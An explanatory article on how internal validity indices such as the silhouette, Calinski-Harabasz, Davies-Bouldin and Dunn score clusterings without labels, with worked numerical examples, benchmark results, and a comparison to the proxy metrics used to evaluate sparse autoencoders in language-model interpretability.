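# Judging a clustering without labels: internal validity indices and the categories found inside AI systems

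## What clustering indices measure and how they come to disagree

Clustering, or cluster analysis, sorts items into groups when nobody has labelled them beforehand. A biologist may cluster cells by the genes active in them, and a librarian may cluster documents by the words they share. The algorithm receives measurements of the items, or the distances between them, and returns groups whose members resemble one another. With no labels to check the result against, people usually judge it with an internal validity index, a formula that gives a grouping a single score based on how close together the members of each group are (compactness) and how far apart the groups are (separation).

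Statisticians have proposed dozens of these formulas, which often rank the same groupings differently. AI researchers have recently met a version of this old problem. Large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots, turn text into long lists of numbers. Researchers extract thousands of candidate categories from those numbers, such as legal terminology or DNA sequences. Because they don't know which categories the model itself uses, they too can judge the candidates only by scores.

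### Partitions, distances and labels

Most clustering algorithms produce a partition, in which each item belongs to exactly one group. The user normally has to choose the number of groups, $k$, in advance. Even a small dataset allows many partitions: six items can form two groups in 31 ways and three groups in 90. No algorithm can try every partition of a dataset of realistic size. The best-known algorithm, k-means, starts from $k$ provisional centres, assigns every item to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the mean of its items (the centroid), and repeats the last two steps until nothing changes.

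Clustering and the indices that judge it both depend on the distances between points. On a line, the distance between two points is the difference between their values. In more dimensions it is usually the straight-line (Euclidean) distance, but other measures of dissimilarity also work. In *Silhouettes*, Rousseeuw (1987) clustered twelve countries using ratings from students in a Belgian political science class, who scored how unlike the countries were on a scale from 1 to 9. He used the average ratings as distances. With $k$ set to 2, the algorithm put four Communist countries and India in one group and the Western and developing countries in the other. With $k$ set to 3, Brazil, India and Zaire formed their own group, and Egypt stayed with the Western countries. Rousseeuw pointed out that such a method returns $k$ groups whatever the data look like, so the groups alone are not evidence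 of structure.

If a ground truth exists, meaning a known correct grouping, an external index can compare the clustering with it. The adjusted Rand index does this pair by pair. Two partitions agree about a pair of items if both put the pair in one group or both separate it. Let $R$ be the share of pairs on which they agree, and $E$ the share one would expect if the items fell at random into groups of the same sizes. Then

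$$\text{ARI} = \frac{R - E}{1 - E},$$

which is 1 for identical partitions and about 0 for unrelated ones. Gagolewski, Bartoszuk and Cena (2022), in *Are Cluster Validity Measures (In)valid?*, used this index to compare experts' groupings with the partitions that 52 internal indices score highest, and often found a poor match. An internal index has no labels to draw on. Its only inputs are the data and the partition.

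### Four formulas

The silhouette starts from individual points. For a point $i$, let $a(i)$ be its average distance to the other members of its own group. Let $b(i)$ be its average distance to the members of the nearest other group. Then

$$s(i) = \frac{b(i) - a(i)}{\max\{a(i),\, b(i)\}},$$

and the index is the mean of $s(i)$ over all points. Compactness enters through $a$ and separation through $b$. A point in a tight, isolated group has a value near 1, a point midway between two groups has a value near 0, and a point closer to another group than to its own has a negative one. (A point alone in its group has no $a(i)$. Rousseeuw set its value to zero and admitted that the choice was arbitrary.)

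Rousseeuw also proposed computing the average for several values of $k$ and choosing the $k$ with the highest average. If $k$ is too low, the algorithm merges natural groups and $a$ grows. If $k$ is too high, it splits a natural group into pieces that lie close together, and $b$ shrinks. For the twelve countries, the average was 0.28 with two groups and 0.33 with three, and no other $k$ up to twelve gave a higher average. India's value with two groups was −0.04, so India fitted the other group slightly better.

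The Calinski-Harabasz index, also known as the variance ratio criterion, uses squared distances to centroids. Write $\mu_j$ for the centroid of group $j$, $n_j$ for its size, $\mu$ for the mean of all $n$ points, and $\mu_{C(i)}$ for the centroid of the group that contains point $x_i$:

$$\text{CH} = \frac{\sum_j n_j \lVert \mu_j - \mu \rVert^2 \,/\, (k-1)}{\sum_i \lVert x_i - \mu_{C(i)} \rVert^2 \,/\, (n-k)}.$$

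The numerator of the Calinski-Harabasz index measures separation, as the spread of the centroids around the overall mean. The denominator measures compactness, as the spread of the points around their own centroids (the within-group sum of squares). The lowest attainable within-group sum can only shrink as $k$ rises, reaching zero once every point is its own group. The divisors $k-1$ and $n-k$ are meant to offset that. K-means tries to minimise the same sum, so at a fixed $k$, as Gagolewski and colleagues note, the ideal k-means solution is also the partition with the highest Calinski-Harabasz score. A high score for a k-means result is therefore weak evidence that k-means was the right method, because the index and the algorithm use the same criterion for a good group.

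The Davies-Bouldin index works with centroids too, but with plain distances. Let $S_i$ be the average distance of group $i$'s members from their centroid:

$$\text{DB} = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{i=1}^{k} \max_{j \neq i} \frac{S_i + S_j}{\lVert \mu_i - \mu_j \rVert}.$$

For each pair of groups, the index divides their combined spread by the distance between their centres. It then takes the largest ratio for each group and averages these over all groups. A lower average is better.

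Dunn's index keeps just two distances from the whole data set:

$$\text{Dunn} = \frac{\text{smallest distance between points in different groups}}{\text{largest distance between points in the same group}}.$$

One stray point can change either extreme. Later authors have replaced the extremes with averages or centroid distances, and Gagolewski and colleagues tested fifteen such combinations.

All four formulas suit compact, roughly round groups. Two long interlocking crescents score badly even when the gap between them is obvious, because the distance from end to end of one crescent is greater than the distance to the other. Density-based clustering validation (DBCV), from 2014, is meant for such shapes. According to the documentation of *dbcv*, a function for the statistics language R, DBCV measures a group's sparseness as the longest link in the shortest network that joins its inner points.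 It measures the separation of two groups as the shortest link between an inner point of one and an inner point of the other. Both measures use a modified distance that lengthens links in thinly populated regions. A crescent can then score well, since each of its points has a near neighbour along the curve.

None of the four classical indices is defined for $k = 1$. The silhouette needs a second group to define $b$, Calinski-Harabasz would divide by zero, and the other two have no pair of groups to compare. A user who picks the $k$ with the best score will therefore always get at least two groups, even if the data have no group structure.

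### Six points on a line

The indices can disagree even on a very small data set, such as the points 0, 1, 4, 5, 20 and 21. The points 20 and 21 form a pair far from the other four, which can be grouped as one loose cluster or two tight pairs.

| Index | Better when | {0,1,4,5}, {20,21} | {0,1}, {4,5}, {20,21} |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silhouette | higher | 0.87 | 0.81 |
| Davies-Bouldin | lower | 0.139 | 0.188 |
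| Calinski-Harabasz | higher | 98.7 | 448 |
| Dunn | higher | 3 | 3 |

The silhouette and Davies-Bouldin indices give two groups a better score than three, Calinski-Harabasz gives three a much better score, and Dunn's index gives both the same score.

For the silhouette, follow the point 0. In the two-group partition its own group contains 1, 4 and 5, so $a = (1+4+5)/3 = 3.33$. The other group lies at an average distance of $b = 20.5$, which gives $s = 0.84$. In the three-group partition $a$ drops to 1, a large gain in compactness. But the nearest other group is now {4,5}, and $b$ drops to 4.5. The first distance has shrunk to 30 per cent of its old value and the second to 22 per cent, so the score goes down, to 0.78. The other three points on the left go the same way:

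- Two groups: 0.84, 0.86, 0.84, 0.78, 0.94, 0.95, with a mean of 0.87.
- Three groups: 0.78, 0.71, 0.71, 0.78, 0.94, 0.94, with a mean of 0.81.

It is the term $b$ that decides the matter. Splitting the left-hand group gives its points a close neighbour they did not have before.

Davies-Bouldin changes for a similar reason. With two groups, the average distances from the centroids are 2 and 0.5, and the centroids (2.5 and 20.5) are 18 apart, so the index is $2.5/18 = 0.139$. With three groups, every average distance is 0.5, but the centroids of {0,1} and {4,5} are only 4 apart, so the sum of their average distances divided by the distance between their centroids is $1/4$. The formula uses each group's worst neighbour, so this value counts once for each of the two groups. The distant group {20,21} contributes $1/16$, and the mean of 0.25, 0.25 and 0.0625 is 0.188.

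Calinski-Harabasz measures separation from the overall mean, 8.5, and has no term for the nearest neighbour. The centroids are about equally spread out around that mean in both partitions, with a between-group sum of 432 for two groups and 448 for three. The within-group sum, however, falls from 17.5 to 1.5. After the divisions, the index is $432/4.375 = 98.7$ for two groups and $224/0.5 = 448$ for three. The difference is mainly due to compactness, and squaring makes its effect larger, since a point 2.5 from its centroid counts twenty-five times as much as a point 0.5 away. With four groups the index drops to 299 at best, because the divisors outweigh the small remaining gain in compactness.

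The tie on Dunn's index is a coincidence. With two groups, the smallest gap is 15 (from 5 to 20) and the largest diameter is 5. With three groups, the smallest gap is 3 (from 1 to 4) and the largest diameter is 1. Gap divided by diameter is 3 in both cases. If the right-hand pair were one unit further out, two groups would score higher than three.

That last remark applies more widely. Put the right-hand pair at 10 and 11 in place of 20 and 21, and the silhouette becomes 0.69 for two groups and 0.77 for three, while Davies-Bouldin becomes 0.31 and 0.22. Both indices now favour three groups, although nothing on the left has moved. Whether 0, 1, 4 and 5 count as one group or two depends, for these indices, on how far away some other points happen to be. Calinski-Harabasz favours three groups wherever the pair goes beyond 5. (A change in the scale of measurement, such as taking logarithms, can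 also change the scores.)

The two partitions agree on 11 of the 15 pairs of points, compared with 7.8 expected by chance, so their adjusted Rand index is 0.44. They disagree only on the four pairs with one point in {0,1} and the other in {4,5}. The arithmetic is correct in both cases, and nothing else in the six numbers could settle which partition is correct.

### Activations and sparse autoencoders

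A language model breaks text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and processes them in a stack of layers. At each layer it computes a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Each list is a point in a space of many dimensions. In Google's Gemma-2-2B, a small open model with 26 layers, each point has 2,304 coordinates. A researcher can collect millions of these points and could, in principle, run k-means on all of them.

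The reason for not stopping there is the superposition hypothesis. According to this hypothesis, a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions, by giving each concept a direction in the space and adding up the directions that apply. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, write an activation as

$$x = \sum_{j=1}^{m} a_j f_j,$$

where the $f_j$ are the underlying directions, $m$ is much larger than the number of dimensions, and most of the weights $a_j$ are zero. A word in a French contract might then carry one direction for French and another for legal language. A partition would have to file it under one or the other.

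A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that tries to find such directions from the activations alone. Its encoder turns an activation $x$ into a long list of weights $z$, nearly all of them zero. Its decoder rebuilds the activation from those weights:

$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\, x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad x \approx \hat{x} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_{j=1}^{m} z_j d_j.$$

Here $\sigma$ is the step that produces the zeros (in one common design it keeps only the $K$ largest weights $z_j$). The matrix $W_{\text{enc}}$, the two $b$ terms and the directions $d_j$ are learned in training, which lowers the squared error $\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2$, often with an added penalty on the size of the weights $z_j$. Each direction $d_j$, together with the inputs that make $z_j$ positive, is called a feature and is a candidate for one of the model's categories. The full set of features is the dictionary.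 For Gemma-2-2B, Korznikov and colleagues trained dictionaries of 73,728 features, 32 for each dimension of $x$.

k-means is the limiting case of this equation. Drop the constant $b_{\text{dec}}$ and require that exactly one weight differ from zero and that this weight equal one. The rebuilt activation is then simply the chosen entry, $\hat{x} = d_{c(x)}$, and the total error becomes

$$\sum_x \lVert x - d_{c(x)} \rVert^2 .$$

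The error is smallest when every point uses its nearest entry and every entry is the mean of the points that use it. Minimizing this error is the k-means objective, and the dictionary is the list of centroids. *Local Identification of Overcomplete Dictionaries* (Schnass, 2014) describes k-means as an extreme case of dictionary learning, the older field from which SAEs descend. *SplInterp* (Budd, Ideami and colleagues, 2025) derives the link to k-means for SAEs. On the six points, the dictionary {2.5, 20.5} leaves an error of 17.5, and the dictionary {0.5, 4.5, 20.5} leaves an error of 1.5. These are the same within-group sums that went into the Calinski-Harabasz index.

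Requiring the weight to equal one matters as much as allowing only one weight. If the weight can vary, a dictionary with a single entry, the number 1, rebuilds all six points without error, using the weights 0, 1, 4, 5, 20 and 21, but it no longer divides them into groups. An SAE lets the weights vary and also allows several entries at once, so it can describe positions within a group as well as differences between groups. Budd and colleagues compared methods on 100 points drawn in a plane from three clusters. The SAEs rebuilt the points more accurately than k-means did, but less accurately than k-means with an extra direction of variation fitted separately inside each cluster. The SAE's advantage over this last method is that its features, unlike the separately fitted directions, keep their meaning from one region of the space to another.

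*Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) falls between the two extremes. It uses a small SAE to cluster the sentences in which a model reasons its way to an answer. The SAE's dictionary is restricted to between 5 and 50 features. Choosing its size amounts to choosing $k$, because the size stands for the number of distinct kinds of reasoning step the model should have. A separate setting limits how many kinds may be active in one sentence.

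### Why the indices do not carry over

SAE features overlap, so they do not form a partition. The SAEs that Korznikov and colleagues trained on Gemma had between 80 and 320 features active at a time, and a token with 80 active features belongs to 80 groups. The silhouette's $a(i)$ requires each point to belong to a single group, and Calinski-Harabasz requires each point to have a single centroid. Dunn's index could still be computed, but it would be useless, because the smallest distance between two groups that share a token is zero, which makes the whole index zero.

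One could force a partition by grouping tokens only when they have exactly the same active features. Budd and colleagues show that an SAE which keeps the $K$ largest weights divides the space into such regions, one for each possible choice of $K$ features. Ten features with three active allow 120 regions. With tens of thousands of features and dozens active, the possible regions vastly outnumber the tokens in any collection, and most tokens would probably be alone in their regions. Assigning each token to its strongest feature would give a manageable partition, but it would lose the overlap that was the reason for using an SAE.

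*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that if two true features overlap completely, so that they always occur together in the data, no reconstruction-based training objective can reliably tell them apart without further assumptions. A single feature that merges the two rebuilds the activations just as well.

### The scores that take their place

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, start from the fact that nobody has ground-truth labels for a language model's internal features. Researchers therefore use proxies, scores that ought to be high if the features are good. The most basic is explained variance:

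$$\text{EV} = 1 - \frac{\text{mean of } \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2}{\text{mean of } \lVert x - \bar{x} \rVert^2},$$

with $\bar{x}$ the average activation. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and a reconstruction that always returns the average scores 0.

Explained variance (EV) is an internal index in the full sense, and in the k-means case it is closely related to Calinski-Harabasz. For the six points it equals the between-group sum divided by the total, which is $432/449.5 = 0.961$ with two groups and $448/449.5 = 0.997$ with three. Calinski-Harabasz is the ratio $\text{EV}/(1-\text{EV})$ multiplied by $(n-k)/(k-1)$. Explained variance lacks that multiplier, so nothing in it offsets the growth of the dictionary, and six groups of one point each would score a perfect 1. Karvonen and colleagues make the same point about SAEs. An SAE of infinite width, with a single feature active at a time,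 could in theory rebuild every activation perfectly, and we would learn nothing about the model from it. For this reason researchers report explained variance alongside the average number of active features, known as L0, and compare SAEs at equal L0. This controls for how many features each activation uses, but not for how many the dictionary holds.

A variant measures how much the reconstruction harms the model's predictions, rather than how far it lies from the original activation. The researcher replaces the activation with its reconstruction, lets the model continue, and records how much worse it predicts the next token. If $H_{\text{orig}}$ is the model's normal prediction loss, $H^*$ its loss with the reconstruction, and $H_0$ its loss with the activation set to zero, the share of loss recovered is $(H^* - H_0)/(H_{\text{orig}} - H_0)$. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024)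 points out that zeroing the activations at the layers in question harms predictions so much that even a poor reconstruction scores well. The paper instead estimates how much training compute would produce a model with the same loss. By that measure, GPT-4 with a 16-million-feature SAE inserted performed like a model trained with 10 per cent of GPT-4's compute.

Korznikov and colleagues tested whether SAEs that reconstruct activations well have also found the true features. They generated artificial activations in 100 dimensions from 3,200 known directions, about 20 of them active at a time. Some directions were common and most were rare. Four SAE designs all reached an explained variance of about 0.71, but three found only 7 to 9 per cent of the true directions, almost all of them common ones, while the fourth found 43 per cent. When every direction was equally frequent, the fourth design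 found nearly all of them. On a real model the true directions are unknown, so only the explained variance could be measured.

Automated interpretability scores measure how well a short description of a feature's meaning predicts where the feature is active. One language model writes the description after reading passages that activate the feature, and a second model uses it to make the predictions. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) treats the description as a classifier that should tell activating passages from others. In the version Korznikov and colleagues ran, the describing model was given up to 15 of the passages that most strongly activated a feature. The predicting model then classified 100 passages, half of them activating, and the score was the share it got right. Guessing yields 0.5, and the features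 of one fully trained SAE averaged 0.90.

The choice of passages and the form of the test both affect the result. Paulo and colleagues found that descriptions based only on the passages that activate a feature most strongly tend to be precise but miss much of what activates it, while descriptions based on passages of every activation strength can become too vague to mean anything. In their "detection" test, the second model judges whole passages, and in "fuzzing" it judges whether the right words are marked. A description that names the right words but the wrong contexts can do well on fuzzing and worse on detection.

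The score is not strictly an internal index, because it depends on what a language model can put into words, and it is not an external one either, because there are no correct labels to compare against. It is also computed for each feature separately, so a dictionary could contain fifty near-copies of one clear feature and all fifty would score well.

Karvonen and colleagues concluded that no single proxy was adequate and built a benchmark with eight measures. One of them, sparse probing, is close to an external index because it takes concepts that people have labelled, such as the sentiment of a review, and measures how well a handful of features can predict the label. The measures disagreed about Matryoshka SAEs, which learn nested dictionaries of increasing size. These SAEs scored slightly worse than other designs on reconstruction at a given sparsity, but much better on tests of whether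 separate concepts get separate features.

Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, measured how much the benchmark's scores disagree, using rank correlation, which is 1 when two scores put the SAEs in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. The average correlation between scores was 0.44 for four SAEs of deliberately different design. It was 0.08 for four variants of one design that differed in a single setting, the sort of comparison developers usually make. Even two versions of sparse probing, one using a single feature and one using ten, tended to put those four variants in opposite orders, with a correlation of −0.4.

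## The view that internal indices can find the right clustering

The disagreement over six points does not show that internal indices are useless. Two formulas can disagree about one small dataset, and one of them can still be right far more often than the other over thousands of datasets. People who trust the indices therefore treat their reliability as something to measure. They generate data whose groups they know, hide the labels, score a set of candidate partitions with each index, and count how often the best score goes to the right partition. If an index succeeds on many kinds of data, they argue, it deserves some trust on similar data whose groups nobody knows. (Korznikov and colleagues' test of sparse autoencoders on artificial activations with known directions follows the same plan.)

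The second part of the argument is a reply to the complaint that "right" is undefined. Every index contains a definition of a good group. Anyone who chooses the silhouette has already decided to look for compact, separated groups, so the only open question is whether the silhouette finds them when they exist.

### From counting clusters to ranking partitions

Later studies followed the design that Milligan and Cooper used in 1985. They ran hierarchical clustering, which merges groups step by step and so yields a partition for every possible number of groups $k$, and counted how often each of 30 indices gave the correct $k$.

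This way of counting can reward an index for choosing the worse partition. *Benchmarking of Clustering Validity Measures Revisited* (Simpson, Campello and Stojanovski, 2025) shows a dataset with four true groups for which k-means returns a poor partition at $k = 4$ and a better one at $k = 3$. An index passes Milligan and Cooper's test on this dataset only if it gives the poor partition the top score. Arbelaitz and colleagues (2013), who also compared 30 indices, avoided the problem by defining the right answer as the candidate closest to the true partition according to an external index, whatever its number of groups.

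A test that only checks whether an index picks the true partition counts slightly wrong and very wrong choices as the same failure. To distinguish them, Vendramin and colleagues (2010) scored every candidate partition of a dataset with both an internal and an external index and measured the correlation between the two sets of scores. They did this for 40 indices on up to 1,080 datasets. In an example from Simpson and colleagues, the silhouette and Dunn's index both give the true partition the top score on one dataset, but across all candidates the silhouette's correlation with the external index is 0.77 and Dunn's is 0.04. If the algorithm had failed to produce the true partition, choosing by the silhouette would have given one nearly as good, and choosing by Dunn's index a much worse one.

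The correlation between an index's scores and the quality of the candidates can also mislead. The Ratkowsky-Lance score often just falls as the number of groups rises. If most of the candidates have too many groups, their quality falls in the same way and the correlation looks excellent, reaching 0.93 in a case given by Simpson and colleagues. Correlation can also make an index look worse than it is, as happened to Calinski-Harabasz in the study by Vendramin and colleagues. Its values rise in a steep curve as partitions improve, but the study used a correlation that only measures straight-line relationships. With rank correlation, which compares only the order of the candidates, Calinski-Harabasz moves up among the best indices.

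### The largest benchmark

Simpson and colleagues tested 26 indices on 16,177 new artificial datasets, with 2 to 50 groups in 2 to 200 dimensions. Some have groups of unequal size, some have slight overlaps between groups, and some have 10 per cent extra points scattered at random. The researchers clustered each dataset with eight algorithms, with $k$ running from 2 to at least 25. They ranked the candidate clusterings by six external indices and added up the ranks, to avoid depending on the quirks of any one index. They also reused 972 easier datasets from Vendramin and colleagues, with compact and well-separated groups.

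In the table, "best candidate found" is the share of cases in which the internal index and the combined external ranking put the same partition first.

| Index | Best candidate found, easy data | Best candidate found, new data | Mean rank correlation, new data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silhouette | 79.6% | 57.2% | 0.69 |
| Calinski-Harabasz | 83.2% | 57.1% | 0.66 |
| DBCV | 79.6% | 54.5% | 0.62 |
| Davies-Bouldin | 54.0% | 47.6% | 0.32 |
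| Dunn | 63.2% | 39.7% | 0.10 |

Three less familiar indices, called WB, Wemmert-Gancarski and point-biserial, did about as well as the first three in the table.

These results support the view. With 24 candidates, a random choice would be right about 4 per cent of the time, and the leading indices were right in more than half of all cases without using labels. When the silhouette missed the best candidate, it still ranked the candidates better than any other index did. On the new data, however, the leading indices missed the best candidate in more than four cases out of ten. Simpson and colleagues also report that in all but 13 datasets at least one index found the best candidate from at least one algorithm. But 26 indices and eight algorithms give 208 chances per dataset, and a user without labels cannot tell which of the 208 results to trust.

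Davies-Bouldin can detect that a partition has merged groups that belong apart, but it is a poor guide to how badly a partition has split groups up. Its mean correlation with the external ranking was 0.59 among candidates with fewer groups than the best one and 0.17 among candidates with more. The silhouette's correlation was about 0.75 in both cases.

Dunn's index fails in another way, often giving nearly the same value to partitions of very different quality. This is presumably because it depends on just two distances, which may stay the same even when most of the partition changes. Simpson and colleagues found no case in their data where they would recommend Dunn or Davies-Bouldin over the other indices.

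The choice of algorithm mattered more than any property of the data. The next table gives the mean rank correlations for five of the eight algorithms. At each step, single linkage merges the two groups with the closest pair of points between them. Gaussian mixtures fit a bell-shaped distribution to each group. Spectral clustering transforms the similarities between points and then runs k-means. HDBSCAN* groups points in dense regions and may leave others out as noise. The CDbw index combines density with distances between groups.

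| Index | k-means | Single linkage | Gaussian mixtures | Spectral | HDBSCAN* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silhouette | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.78 | 0.88 |
| Calinski-Harabasz | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| CDbw | 0.64 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.81 |
| Davies-Bouldin | 0.26 | 0.49 | −0.01 | 0.23 | 0.76 |
| Dunn | −0.03 | 0.12 | 0.03 | −0.02 | 0.62 |

CDbw ranks first of 26 indices for single linkage but eleventh for spectral clustering. The silhouette ranks first for k-means and HDBSCAN* but seventh for single linkage. Even Davies-Bouldin does well on partitions from HDBSCAN*, so an index's success depends partly on the candidate partitions it has to rank. Users know which algorithm they ran and can choose an index to match. Overlap and noise also change the ranking of the indices, but users can't determine either from unlabelled data. Simpson and colleagues therefore advise using several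 of the reliable indices together.

### Checking the yardstick

The benchmark assumes that the external indices rank the candidates correctly. To check this, Simpson and colleagues built candidates whose order of quality they fixed in advance. Starting from the true partition, they repeatedly merged the two most similar groups to get a series with too few groups. They also split the groups one at a time, largest first, each along its widest direction, to get a series with too many. The true partition came first in both series.

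Calinski-Harabasz gave the true partition the top score in 90 per cent of the merged series and 98 per cent of the split series. The silhouette did so in 75 and 91 per cent, and Davies-Bouldin in 74 and 94. Davies-Bouldin is therefore about as good as the silhouette when the candidates are tidy, and its low scores in the main test are probably due largely to the messier partitions that real algorithms return. Ratkowsky-Lance scored 99 per cent on the split series and 3 per cent on the merged one. Every wrong candidate in the split series has too many groups, so an index that simply favours fewer groups will score almost perfectly there.

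The external indices agreed perfectly with the known order when the candidates had different numbers of groups. When all candidates had the same number, the agreement nearly vanished, with average correlations of about −0.07 for merged groups and 0.19 for split ones. The usual external indices use only labels, so merging two distant groups can count the same as merging two neighbouring ones, although it is a much worse mistake geometrically.

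This weakens another part of the study, in which Simpson and colleagues compared partitions with equal $k$ from all eight algorithms. With the correct $k$, the silhouette agreed with the external ranking on the best candidate in 55.5 per cent of cases. With 30 per cent too few groups the share fell to 34 per cent, and with 30 per cent too many to 38.7. Some of that drop may be the fault of the external indices. (For this part the researchers had added a seventh external index, which takes distances into account. With the number of groups fixed, its average correlation with the known order was 0.45 for merged groups, far above the others, but −0.03 for split ones.)

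### What the benchmark leaves out

Each artificial group is a roundish cloud of points around a centre, and the groups differ only in how the points thin out towards the edge. Most of the indices assume roundish groups, so the benchmark tests them on data that fits their assumption. That is fair if, as the argument goes, a user of the silhouette has already chosen this kind of group, but it doesn't show how the indices behave on long, curved or nested groups. Every dataset also has at least two groups, and every dimension carries information about them, which is seldom true of real measurements.

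The main test also leaves out the cases where clustering failed. Out of 129,416 combinations of a dataset and an algorithm, Simpson and colleagues removed 14,927, or about 11.5 per cent, because no candidate reached an adjusted Rand index of 0.6. Most of these came from single linkage and a related method. The researchers reason that no index can sensibly rank a list of bad partitions. The exclusion is defensible for comparing indices with one another, but it is a serious gap for someone who wants to know how far to trust a score, because the filter uses the true labels. A user with unlabelled data cannot tell whether an algorithm has produced any good partitions, and one of them will get the best score even if all are bad.

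### A different verdict on Davies-Bouldin

In *The Silhouette coefficient and the Davies-Bouldin index are more informative*, Chicco and colleagues (2025) recommend those two indices over Dunn, Calinski-Harabasz and two others for judging two convex groups found by k-means. (A group is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it.) They criticise earlier benchmarks for focusing on the "correct" number of groups. Instead, they kept $k$ at 2, changed the data step by step, and checked whether each index got worse as the groups blurred together or better as they moved apart.

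The silhouette, Davies-Bouldin and Dunn indices followed the change on all five artificial shapes, and Calinski-Harabasz followed it on three. However, when the two groups had merged into a single cloud, k-means still cut it in half, and the silhouette of the halves stayed at about 0.5, which didn't indicate a bad partition. Davies-Bouldin did indicate one, so Chicco and colleagues want researchers to use both indices.

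Chicco and colleagues then used health records from patients with five conditions. These records have no known true groups, so they made their own reference groups. The first patient in the table starts group A, and the first patient who differs from that one by more than a threshold starts group B. Each other patient joins the group whose starting patient is close enough, and the procedure discards patients who are close to neither. k-means then clusters the remaining patients. They did this with a strict and a looser threshold and checked whether each index moved in the same direction as the adjusted Rand index between the k-means clusters and the reference groups. The silhouette and Davies-Bouldin indices did so for all five datasets, Dunn for three and Calinski-Harabasz for two.

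The strict threshold discards nearly everyone in some of the datasets. It keeps only 11 of the 425 patients with depression and heart failure, while the looser one keeps 82. These differences in sample size affect Calinski-Harabasz because its formula contains the factor $n - k$, so the index grows with the number of points even if the groups are no better separated. For the sepsis patients, the index rose from 500 to 561 as the number of patients grew from 413 to 1,052. Chicco and colleagues counted this as a failure because agreement with the reference groups had fallen. But if both values are divided by $n - 2$, the index falls too, from 1.22 to 0.53. With the same correction, the heart failure result falls from 3.16 to 0.38, and the diabetes result changes by 19 per cent, just inside the 20 per cent margin that the study treats as no change. Calinski-Harabasz would then have agreed with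 the reference in all five datasets. It ranked low in this test because the study compared samples of different sizes, which the index was never meant to do.

According to PeerJ's *Review History*, one of the two reviewers made more general objections. The reviewer called the restriction to two groups "overly simplistic", doubted that the paper's own reference groups could serve as a gold standard, and asked for a measure of how strongly each index agreed with the reference instead of a yes or no. After the first revision, the reviewer found that the experiments had not addressed these points. The editor then asked for tests with more than two groups on published benchmark data, and accepted the next version without further outside review.

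The published article does include such tests, on five artificial datasets with between two and ten groups allowed. The silhouette, Davies-Bouldin, Dunn and Calinski-Harabasz indices each found the known number of groups in three of the five datasets, so Davies-Bouldin no longer had an advantage. Simpson and colleagues' results suggest why it looked so strong before. Davies-Bouldin is weak at judging partitions with too many groups, and a study that always uses two groups will rarely contain such partitions.

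### What happens when an index is maximised

All of these tests apply the index to a short list of candidate partitions. Gagolewski and colleagues asked which partition would score highest if every possible partition were a candidate. If an index measures the quality of a clustering, the partition with the highest score should be one that experts would accept.

For each of 62 datasets, they took the number of groups from the experts' labels and assembled about 100 starting partitions, including the experts' own and others produced by clustering algorithms, search heuristics and random assignment. From each start, a program tried moving each point to every other group, made the move that gave the highest score, and repeated this until 250 steps had brought no improvement. This search may miss the highest-scoring partition. But if it finds one that scores higher than the experts' partition,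 then the experts' partition was not the best by that index, and a more thorough search could not change that.

Gagolewski and colleagues then measured the agreement between the winning partition and the experts' labels with the adjusted Rand index, using the best match where experts had given several labellings. The average was 0.49 for Calinski-Harabasz, 0.44 for the silhouette and 0.31 for Davies-Bouldin, whose median was only 0.12. Dunn's index, near the bottom in the benchmark by Simpson and colleagues, did better than all three, with an average of 0.58 and a median of 0.74. This is probably because many of the 62 datasets contain rings, spirals and other shapes that are clearly separated but not round, and the smallest gap between groups is a good guide to such shapes. An ordinary mixture of Gaussians, fitted without any index, reached 0.63. The best indices, at about 0.72, were new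 ones that compare only neighbouring points. Gagolewski and colleagues both designed these indices and assembled the collection of datasets, so the results need independent testing.

Davies-Bouldin did badly because the partitions it rates best are often degenerate, with nearly all the points in one group and a handful in the others. Its typical partition scored 0.95, compared with 0.13 for Calinski-Harabasz, on a scale of inequality where 0 means groups of equal size and values near 1 mean that one group has almost all the points.

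For example, suppose we want to split the twelve points 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 8, 9, 10, 11, 12, 20 and 21 into two groups.

| Index | Better when | Cut between 4 and 8 | Cut between 12 and 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davies-Bouldin | lower | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| Calinski-Harabasz | higher | 19.8 | 19.4 |

With the cut between 12 and 20, the pair on the right has an average distance from its centroid of only 0.5, and the ten other points have one of 4. Davies-Bouldin adds the two numbers and divides by the distance between the centroids, 14.5. The size of the groups plays no part, so the tightness of two points counts as much as the looseness of ten. A stray pair is also far from everything else, which makes the divisor large. Calinski-Harabasz adds up squared distances over all points, so two tight points cannot make up for ten loose ones, and here it narrowly favours the more even cut. In a dataset of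 several thousand points there is nearly always some close pair at the edge. (A single point would be tighter still, but Gagolewski and colleagues set the spread of one-point groups to infinity to rule them out.)

A version of the silhouette that averages within each group and then over the groups, instead of over all points, has the same defect. Maximising it gave even more unequal groups than Davies-Bouldin did, with an average agreement of 0.15 and a median of 0.

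### Scoring k-means with its own objective

Calinski-Harabasz avoids lopsided groups, but its average agreement with the experts (0.49) is almost the same as that of k-means (0.50). At a fixed $k$, the same clustering is optimal for both, so the index cannot do much better or worse than the algorithm.

This makes one common use of the index circular. Suppose a researcher clusters some data with k-means, single linkage and a Gaussian mixture, all with five groups, and reports that k-means has the highest Calinski-Harabasz score. Unless k-means failed to reach its own optimum, that result was guaranteed, even if the true groups were five long parallel strips that single linkage had separated perfectly. On the 62 datasets, the Gaussian mixture agreed with the experts better than k-means did, yet none of its partitions could have scored higher on this index than the optimal k-means solution.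 If a new variant of k-means scores higher on Calinski-Harabasz, it is a better optimiser, but not necessarily better at finding groups. Explained variance raises the same problem for sparse autoencoders, because they are trained to reduce the error that the score measures.

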